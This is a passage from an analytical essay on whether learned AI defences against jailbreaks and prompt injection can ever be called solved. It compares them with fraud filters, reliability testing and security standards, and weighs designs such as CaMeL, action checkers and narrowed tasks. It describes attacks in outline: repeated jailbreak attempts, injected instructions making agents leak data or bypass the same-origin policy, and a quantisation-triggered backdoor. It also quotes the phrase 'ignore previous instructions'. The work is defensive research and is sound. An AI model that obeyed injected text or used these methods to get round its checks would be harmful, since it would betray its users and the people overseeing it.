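Email providers and banks have used learned defences against determined adversaries for decades. A spam filter uses a message's wording, links and sender to estimate whether the recipient wants it. A bank's fraud model scores each card payment using details such as the amount, the place and the customer's past purchases.

Neither a spam filter nor a card-fraud detector can always be right, because the information it receives is sometimes too little to determine the answer. The same newsletter may be welcome to one person and spam to another. An expensive laptop bought abroad may mean that a thief has the card or that the customer is on holiday.

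Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model blocks 90 per cent of the fraudulent payments and 0.5 per cent of the honest ones. Each day it therefore blocks 900 fraudulent payments and about 5,000 honest ones, and misses 100 fraudulent ones. A stricter model would catch more of those 100 but would also block more honest payments. At some point, blocking one more fraudulent payment would cost the bank more than it saved.

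This is why people in these fields talk about controlling fraud or spam. They manage a rate that rises when criminals find a new method and falls when defenders respond, and they deliberately leave it above zero.

The failures that remain in fraud and spam classifiers are tolerable largely because people can limit the harm afterwards. A bank can cancel the card, recover some payments and refund the customer, and someone who receives spam can delete it. An agent's mistakes are sometimes this easy to correct, for example when it adds a false calendar entry, but nobody can undo the leak of a confidential document once a stranger has read it.

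Banks also find out about many of their failures, because customers check their statements and complain. A person whose agent leaked a file may never learn of it. The developer would then have no reliable count of successful attacks, and so could not control their rate. Banks' experience therefore supports using learned defences for agents whose actions are visible, reversible and limited in value. It offers much less support for giving an agent unrestricted access to someone's private files.

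### How small rates add up

A rate that looks low for one attempt can be high for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic called a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt a meaningful risk. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that, at this rate, an attacker has about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98 per cent chance in 400.

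Real attempts are rarely independent. On the benchmark of 1,130 competition attacks, 0.2 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without extra safeguards, as did 2.0 per cent of attackers with 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 3.0 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 3.1 per cent for single attempts and 20.0 per cent after 15 attempts, compared with the 38 per cent expected if attempts were independent.

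As in the coding tests, the likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others, so repeated attempts soon succeed against the easy ones and add little against the hard ones. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for this pattern in jailbreaks.

Two systems with the same single-attempt failure rate can differ greatly in how well they withstand a persistent attacker. For example, two systems might both fail in 0.2 per cent of single attempts. In the first, every scenario has a 0.2 per cent chance of failing on each attempt. In the second, 2 per cent of scenarios fail one time in ten and the rest never fail. After 1,000 attempts per scenario, the attacker would have broken about 86 per cent of scenarios in the first system but only 2 per cent in the second.

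Feng and colleagues therefore estimate how an attack's probability of success varies between harmful requests. Using 100 attempts at each request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the prompt had a lower success rate at first than a more sophisticated one, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

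Even at a low success rate, successful attacks also add up across users. At 0.2 per cent, a million exposures to attacks would lead to about 2,000 successes. If software limited the loss from each to £50, the total would be at most about £100,000. If each success let the attacker transfer £20,000, the total would be about £40 million. The same success rate could be acceptable for a shopping assistant with a small budget and unacceptable for an assistant that pays a company's suppliers.

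The figure of 2,000 is an average, so the real number could be very different. If the 0.2 per cent comes from a few attacks that nearly always work, a criminal who finds one can put it on a popular website and succeed against almost every agent that reads it.

### Testing for very rare failures

A developer might respond by aiming for a much lower rate, such as one in a million. Showing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million trials without a failure, by the 3/n rule. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants learned long ago that such testing has limits.

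*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

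Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

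Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion of a system should conclude from a perfect record. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has only an even chance of running another thousand without one. By the same reasoning, if 3 million attacks in a row had failed, the chance that the next billion would all fail too would be about 0.3 per cent.

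Someone can justify more confidence only by starting with a good reason to expect success, such as the design of a parameterised query.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. They cited British nuclear guidance under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and had to add separate protection if they needed a lower failure rate. Similarly, a spending limit on an AI agent lets its owner bound the loss without knowing how often attackers will deceive the model.

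Testing a language model is much faster than testing an aircraft. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that engineers can test quickly. Developers can test a language model quickly too, by running thousands of copies at once. If each trial took ten seconds, 1,000 copies would complete 3 million trials in a little over eight hours.

But Littlewood and Strigini observed in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that once testing becomes easy, the main uncertainty moves to the test equipment and to whatever decides if an output is correct. A judge that wrongly reports success once in 10,000 failed attacks would produce about 300 false alarms in 3 million trials. One that misses successful attacks could make a vulnerable model appear never to fail.

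The trials must also resemble real use. A developer could reach 3 million trials by running each of the 1,130 competition attacks about 2,650 times. The developer would get a precise estimate for those attacks but learn very little about others.

A prompt that has produced only safe answers may still have a small probability of producing a dangerous one, and researchers can often calculate that probability from the model's internal scores. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extended it to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

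Extrapolating from a small set of prompts to a larger one could warn a developer about failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test, but both sets have to come from the same source. In the misuse tests, a model wrote all the prompts in advance and never adapted them to the target's answers.

### Attackers look for the failures

Aircraft software meets whatever conditions the weather and the pilots happen to produce, whereas an attacker searches for conditions that make a system fail. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) examined whether engineers could measure security as they measure reliability, and found several obstacles.

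Time is the wrong scale for a security failure rate, because a badly protected system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, including money, skill and time spent practising on other systems. A defender could then estimate the average effort needed for a breach.

Effort is harder to measure than time, partly because failed attacks can be useful. Someone who has tried 900 of 1,000 possible passwords hasn't broken in, but needs at most 100 more guesses and could sell the list of wrong ones. Attackers also invent new methods after the tests. Better training alone can overturn an earlier result, as the stronger version of Shade did for Opus 5.

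Breaches also come in clusters, because an attacker who finds an attack that works can often repeat it with little effort. A failure rate of one in a million is therefore much less reassuring than it would be if every attacker had to choose attacks at random.

The tiny chance of guessing an AES key is acceptable because wrong guesses give no hints and finding one person's key doesn't help with anyone else's. The probability therefore stays low for every attacker who has to guess, however clever. The measured failure rate of a learned defence, by contrast, describes only the attackers who took part in the test. A low rate can be a good reason to use the product, but it doesn't show that the attack has become infeasible.

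### What a claimed rate should include

Littlewood and colleagues concluded that any security figure must name the environment it applies to. For a learned defence, an honest claim would include:

- **The attacker:** what they know about the defence, and whether they can adapt to it.
- **The budget:** how many attempts they get, and how much money, computing power and practice beforehand.
- **The surface:** which product and safeguards they attack, and whether they do so through email, web pages or some other route.
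- **The date:** when the test took place and on which version of the model.
- **The retest:** when the developer will repeat the test with new attacks, and what result would make it restrict or withdraw the product.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that testers should choose the number of attempts before they start, so they can't stop when the results look good. They should report the success rate both per attempt and over the whole series, with confidence intervals, and say how similar the attempts were.

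For Opus 5, such a claim might read: "In July 2026, without extra safeguards, 2.0 per cent of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts, using 1,130 attacks written for other models." The September figure of 4.8 per cent came from newer attacks and different safeguards. Readers of the full claim could see that the conditions had changed, which they could not tell from "98 per cent secure" alone.

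## Criteria for calling a class solved, and whether a learned defence could meet them

A failure rate can support a claim of mitigation if it is reported with the attacker, the budget and the date. Calling a class solved is a stronger claim, because it implies that the next attack will also fail, whoever carries it out. The eight criteria below are a proposal for when that claim is justified, and no standards body has adopted them.

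1. **Property:** The claim defines the attack by what it achieves, not by a list of known examples.
2. **Every input:** An argument shows that the attack fails for every input the definition covers.
3. **Trusted base:** The assumptions are explicit, and the parts that must work correctly are small enough for someone to check.
4. **Enforcement:** A program can check that developers have used the fix everywhere.
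5. **Attack:** Skilled people who know the design have tried to break it, and every success traces back to a broken assumption.
6. **Field record:** Deployed systems that use the fix have the record that the argument predicts.
7. **Usefulness:** The protected system still does its job.
8. **Change:** The guarantee survives updates and retraining, or the developer can re-establish it automatically.

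### How people were misled without them

StruQ looked almost immune to prompt injection when its designers tested it mainly with one injected instruction, but adaptive attacks later succeeded every time. A list of known attacks is a poor definition of a vulnerability class because attackers can use attacks that aren't on it. David C warns against filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since they can be reworded endlessly. By contrast, the claim for parameterised queries is that no input changes the structure of the command, so it doesn't depend on a list of tricks such as quotation marks.

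In the coding tests of Opus 5, a better-trained attacker got past a defence that had stopped nearly all of the original attacker's attempts. There was no argument that the defence would hold for every input, so the low success rate had mostly measured the original attacker's skill.

Programmers relied on PostgreSQL's escaping functions without knowing that the functions depended on an assumption about how text is encoded. If someone had written that assumption down, a tester could have tried badly encoded text years earlier.

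Even a complete fix protects only the programs that use it, and asking developers whether they use it isn't enough. Searching the code for `prepareStatement` isn't enough either, because a program can join a visitor's text to the SQL command before calling that function and still be vulnerable.

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image-classifier defences, most of whose designers had attacked their own work and found it sound. Where an attack succeeds matters as much as whether it succeeds. Random testing found bugs in the CompCert compiler, but only in parts the proof did not cover, which made the proof more credible. The attack on HAWK was more damaging because it did not depend on a mistake by the scheme's users.

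Good test results can also conflict with experience outside the laboratory. Soon after Anthropic published tests in which no attack succeeded, an outside researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's program. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's Chrome extension and an agent's memory. A lack of reported failures in the field is evidence that a defence works only if people would notice the failures.

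A defence can also stop every attack by preventing most ordinary work. In one test, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than a third of its ordinary tasks. Rando and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US standards institute NIST, therefore recommends measuring robustness and accuracy together.

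Guarantees can also lapse when someone changes the system. Anthropic's misuse classifiers made Opus 5 easier to hijack in coding tests because they passed some requests to an older model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a less visible case involving quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and harmfully after this routine step. A buyer who tested only the full-precision version would miss the harmful behaviour.

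The change may even be in another part of the product. Since 1995, browsers have followed the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in AI agents. In four of them, instructions hidden on one page could make the agent read data from another site. The agent had legitimate access to both sites, so an attacker could bypass the policy without exploiting a flaw in the code that enforces it.

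### What existing standards require

Published standards cover several of these criteria, but they are usually designed to show that a product is secure enough for some purpose, not that an attack has been eliminated.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that the assistant does not raise expected harm above a chosen threshold, which can be true even if some jailbreaks succeed.

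The argument depends on time. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer uses the result to estimate the expected harm per year:

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer then subtracts the harm that would occur without the assistant.

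Safeguards reduce p(t) by slowing the attacker down. For example, suppose an attacker with an unprotected model would have a 10 per cent chance of success after 30 days, and getting the same answers past the safeguards would add 60 days. The chance would then reach 10 per cent only after 90 days, by which time many attackers will have given up.

Clymer and colleagues also plan for the safeguards to fail. In their simulation, the risk crossed the threshold about three months after the arrival of a jailbreak that works for every request, so a developer who repaired the safeguards or restricted access within one month would be in time. But the numbers were only illustrative, and they concede that such a case is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers. Their case also covers only novices with less than $30,000.

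Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly aims to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". A good safety case can justify releasing a model and, unlike the eight criteria, estimates the harm to the public. It cannot justify calling a class solved, because nothing in it covers every prompt.

Under Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating security products, evaluators check a product against stated properties, threats and assumptions. The result is meaningful only for those properties and the methods used to test them. The standard also defines countering a threat as either eradicating or mitigating it, so a buyer can't tell from a certificate alone which of these the product does.

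Common Criteria has seven levels of assurance. A product must resist attackers with basic skill and resources at level 2, and highly capable attackers at levels 6 and 7. A residual vulnerability is a weakness that only an attacker stronger than expected could exploit. For instance, if evaluators had expected only the original version of Shade, they might have classed the weaknesses that the stronger version found in Opus 5 as residual. Level 7 also requires formal methods, and the standard limits its practical use to products with "tightly focused security functionality".

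Common Criteria is strictest about change. CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* gives the example of a product whose certificate no longer applies once it goes from version 1.0 to 1.0.1. The developer can have the certificate extended by showing that the changes did not weaken the product. But CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), which sets these rules, warns that an extension gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate. Evaluators have to attack the product again to provide that assurance, even if the product has not changed. AI developers need both checks, because they retrain their models often and attackers keep improving.

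In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues set no pass mark and leave each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, since that depends on the use. They observe that many defences lack provable guarantees, and suggest that designers may want to assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text. They still consider testing worthwhile, because it can close off many attacks and make the rest too difficult for some attackers.

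DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a page from the German standards body, lists an international project, begun in February 2026, to extend Common Criteria to AI functions. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard released for comment in May 2026, is meant to provide objective criteria for whether a measure adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. If "adequately" allows for some successful attacks, a defence could meet this standard without eliminating the vulnerability.

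### Scoring the cases

The table applies the eight criteria to the main cases. Each row states the specific claim being scored, because a broader claim would score lower. "Unknown" means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Claim | Property | Every input | Trusted base | Enforcement | Attack | Field record | Usefulness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced parameterised queries stop SQL injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
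| Rust stops memory errors | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can break AES in practice | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certified image classifiers resist small pixel changes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Partly |
| Trained defences stop jailbreaks | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trained defences stop prompt injection | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
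| CaMeL-style designs stop injected steps and forbidden actions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Partly |
| Scanners find backdoors | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes | No |

The perfect score for SQL injection covers only software in which a program enforces the fix, such as Google's. Some readers will dispute the score because CISA and the FBI still call the flaw prevalent. The guarantee depends mainly on the part of the database that sets the structure of a command before any value arrives. Engineers can examine that part separately, although the database as a whole is a large program to trust.

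Rust falls short because its trusted base is still too large for anyone to have fully checked, as the bugs in its standard library showed. Those bugs don't lower Rust's score for "attack", because they came from a broken assumption. If the effort to verify the library succeeds, Rust's score for the trusted base should rise.

Nobody has proved that every practical attack on AES will fail. The evidence for its security is more than 25 years of failed attempts to break it, judged against an exact definition of a break. In a set of slides, Vassilev attributes the growth of research on attacking AI partly to the lack of information-theoretic guarantees, which hold even against unlimited computing power. AES lacks them too, because an attacker with enough computing power could try every key. But for AES, unlike for AI defences, cryptographers have a well-tested estimate of how much computation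 an attack needs.

AES also scores "partly" on enforcement. A program can check the cipher's output against published test values, but a match doesn't show that the keys are random or that the running time reveals nothing about them.

Certified classifiers do well only because the claim is narrow. For adversarial examples in general, the score for "property" would be "no", since nobody has specified every change to a photograph that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Attackers have exploited rounding errors to defeat certificates that assumed exact arithmetic. Developers can recompute certificates after retraining, but this takes time and the new model may receive fewer of them.

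The trained defences get a "yes" for enforcement because a developer can easily check that a classifier runs on every request, though this confirms only that the defence is switched on. Prompt injection does slightly better than jailbreaks on "property" because a program can check whether an agent sent a particular email, although nobody has defined in general which instructions an agent should ignore.

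CaMeL's security argument doesn't depend on how its models behave, so a developer can retrain them without weakening it. Adding a tool is riskier because it needs a new policy, and so is connecting several agents, which has let an attacker's text return as a trusted request. Two other scores remain uncertain because researchers have tested these designs mainly on benchmarks with fixed attacks.

For backdoors, even a long record without incidents would mean little, because the attacker may be waiting for a more valuable target.

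### Wording for partial results

A result that falls short of "solved" can still be valuable, and more exact wording lets a reader see how far it goes:

| Evidence | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| A guarantee for part of a class | "Eliminated for this action under these assumptions: no email can add a step to the agent's plan if the interpreter works correctly and the user's request is trustworthy." |
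| Long public attack without a proof | "No known practical attack on full AES-128 as of December 2026, for attackers who see only its inputs and outputs." |
| A certificate | "No change within a distance of 0.5 alters this label, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the certificate is wrong." |
| A trial | "No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in July 2026, with ten attempts at each, using attacks developed against earlier models." |
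| A repair | "Fixed in version 17.6.5. Similar flaws may remain." |

"No known attack" should come with an account of who looked and for how long, because the phrase would have been accurate both for a cipher that nobody had studied and for HAWK after two years of expert review. In HAWK's case, "attack" would have to mean one better than those its designers had allowed for.

A percentage should be published with what was counted as well as the date. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against instructions hidden in outside material. A buyer can't tell from the second figure alone whether it counts attempts or scenarios that withstood many attempts. If it counts attempts, about one in 35 succeeds and a patient attacker would soon get through, whereas the result is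 much stronger if it counts scenarios.

David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce it. He adds that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Certifying the network

Trained defences score badly on the criteria mainly because nobody can tell what they will do with an untested input. The most direct remedy is to use a verifier to prove that the network has the required property for every permitted input. The developer would run the verifier again after each update.

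This already works for very small networks with numerical inputs, such as those that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Researchers can also measure how close they are to a complete answer because, as Schwinn and colleagues explain, successful attacks give a lower bound on a model's vulnerability and certificates give an upper bound. For the CIFAR-10 classifier certified against changes of up to 8 levels, the two bounds nearly meet. The verifier proved 35.49 per cent of the images safe and left only 1.34 per cent undecided, so the true share of safe images is between 35.49 and 36.83 per cent. For jailbreaks of a large language model, researchers have many attacks but no certificate that covers all prompts, so the true vulnerability could be almost anything above the lower bound.

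Model size is one obstacle. Vassilev and colleagues say verification would have to handle today's large models and keep up with rapid changes in their code at an acceptable cost. Companies in avionics and cryptography use formal methods mainly where regulations require it, because the methods are expensive. Even for the small image classifiers, a verifier that needed its full 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images would take nearly four months on one machine. AI coding tools now help people write verifiers, so much faster ones may well appear.

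Even a faster verifier needs a property to verify, and nobody has defined one for "harmful answer". Rando and colleagues discuss the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a model should never give certain answers, whatever the context. A defence based on this view would not need to compare each prompt with an original, but it would still have to recognise the forbidden answer in every form, including when a user asks for it in separate harmless pieces.

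### Letting the model propose and simple code check

A developer can get a guarantee without proving anything about the network by having a small piece of ordinary code accept or reject each action or program the model proposes. The guarantee depends only on this checker, so it still holds if the model is retrained, or even if an attacker controls the model completely.

Mathematicians and programmers already use models to produce answers that a separate program checks. A model can write a proof that no person understands, and a proof checker will still reject it if any step is wrong. A model can also write Rust, and the compiler will reject code that breaks the ownership rules, although someone has to ban or review unsafe blocks. In both cases, finding a good answer is much harder than checking one, so it makes sense to have a model look for it.

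Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and a checker permits a payment only if the payee is on a list that the agent can't edit, the amount is at most £500, and the day's total stays below £2,000. Whatever an attacker writes in an invoice, no money goes to an unlisted account and the company loses less than £2,000 a day. An engineer could completely verify the checker's few lines of code. But an attacker could still get the agent to pay the wrong listed supplier, and the agent couldn't pay a new supplier until a person added it to the list.

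The checker also needs enough information to decide. It can compare an account number with a list, but it can't determine from a supplier's message whether a new number is genuine. David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, which avoids many such judgements. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let that stranger do. This rule is easy to check and blocks the recruiter's CV attack almost entirely, but it also prevents the agent from acting on legitimate requests in the email.

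Strictly speaking, this approach does not produce a learned defence that meets the criteria, because the system's security comes from code that a person can read and not from the learned part, which makes the system useful. For agents that take actions, it is still the most promising of the three approaches, because its guarantee doesn't depend on understanding the model. It helps little when the harm lies in what a chatbot says, since a simple program can't detect harmful text.

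### Narrowing the task

The third approach is to give the model a job so limited that developers can list everything that could go wrong. Products that reach the highest level of Common Criteria also do so through limited scope, with only a few security functions.

A model might read customers' emails and forward each to one of six departments. The surrounding software accepts only a department's name, and the model has no other output. An attacker can get an email sent to the wrong department, but can't make the model send a message, delete a file or write anything offensive. Even if the model had access to a secret, its choice could reveal at most log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits per email. Leaking a one-kilobyte file this way would take more than 3,000 emails, and the attacker would have to see where each one went.

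Theft of a whole file by a single injected email is therefore impossible in this system, even if the model does not resist injection. Misrouting remains possible. If that matters, the developer could try to certify the model against particular changes, which is more feasible for a small classifier than for a general assistant.

Both the definition of harm and the range of possible outputs have to be narrow. For example, a developer might define harm as revealing one particular password, and block any answer that contains it. A user could still ask for it backwards or one letter at a time. Restricting the model to six possible answers prevents these attacks without anyone having to anticipate them.

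Rando and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers study small, formal problems, such as jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a prefix of fixed length. They argue that researchers who can't solve such problems have little hope of solving the broader ones. Solving the small problems would teach researchers something about defences but would not protect chatbot users, because real attackers can write whatever they like.

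Developers could also remove a dangerous ability from a model instead of guarding it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the argument that such a model is safe an inability safety case. If a model doesn't know how to make a weapon, no jailbreak will get the instructions out of it. But the evidence for inability is usually that the model fails a set of test tasks, which is another finite test of a learned system. A skilled enough user may also be able to supply the missing knowledge.

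No existing learned defence meets the criteria for a general assistant, and each of these approaches gets its guarantee by removing something that makes the assistant general. A small certified controller or a model that chooses among six departments can come much closer to meeting them. Developers would need to decide which parts of an assistant's work can be done within such limits, instead of looking for one defence that covers all of it.

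### Is the bar too high?

SQL injection is the only case with a perfect score, yet it still turns up in new products. It counts as solved because any developer can now eliminate it from a product and check that it is gone. The field record covers only systems that use the fix, since otherwise no class could be called solved while some programmers still failed to apply it. Anyone who uses "solved" to mean eradicated should give evidence from software in general, including systems that don't use the fix.

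AES falls short on two of the criteria, yet most engineers would trust it more than a new system with a proof that few people have read. They would be right to, because the proof may have an unnoticed gap and AES has withstood far more scrutiny. The criteria are therefore a poor way to rank systems by how much to trust them. They identify what kind of claim the evidence supports, and "no known practical attack after 25 years" is a very strong claim even though it differs from "solved".

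A high bar could also do harm if it led people to dismiss useful mitigations. A company that rejected Anthropic's safeguards for being imperfect might instead ask its staff to approve every command, which would probably protect it less. People who find a learned defence's failure rate low enough can reasonably choose it without calling the problem solved.

### Is the bar too low?

The opposite objection is that a developer can meet the criteria by assuming away the hard part. For example, anyone can prove that prompt injection is impossible by assuming that the model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The proof covers every input and its assumption is explicit, but the developer still has to make the model behave as assumed, which is the original problem.

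Two checks help expose this. Someone must be able to verify the assumption without first solving the original problem, and the attacker must not be able to make it false. Erase-and-check fails the first check because it assumes a filter that recognises harmful requests. SmoothLLM fails the second because an attacker can write a jailbreak that still works after a few characters change. Parameterised queries pass both, since the developer chooses the database and a visitor can't alter it by typing into a form.

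CaMeL passes these checks less clearly, because although an attacker can't normally change the user's request, the user may paste text into it that an attacker wrote. A developer could put pasted text in a separate field and treat it as untrusted.

A narrow definition of a class can hide a problem, just as a convenient assumption can. For example, the attack on Claude Code may not count as prompt injection. An honest claim that a class is solved should therefore list the related attacks that still work, so that a user worried about stolen files doesn't have to know which class the theft belongs to.
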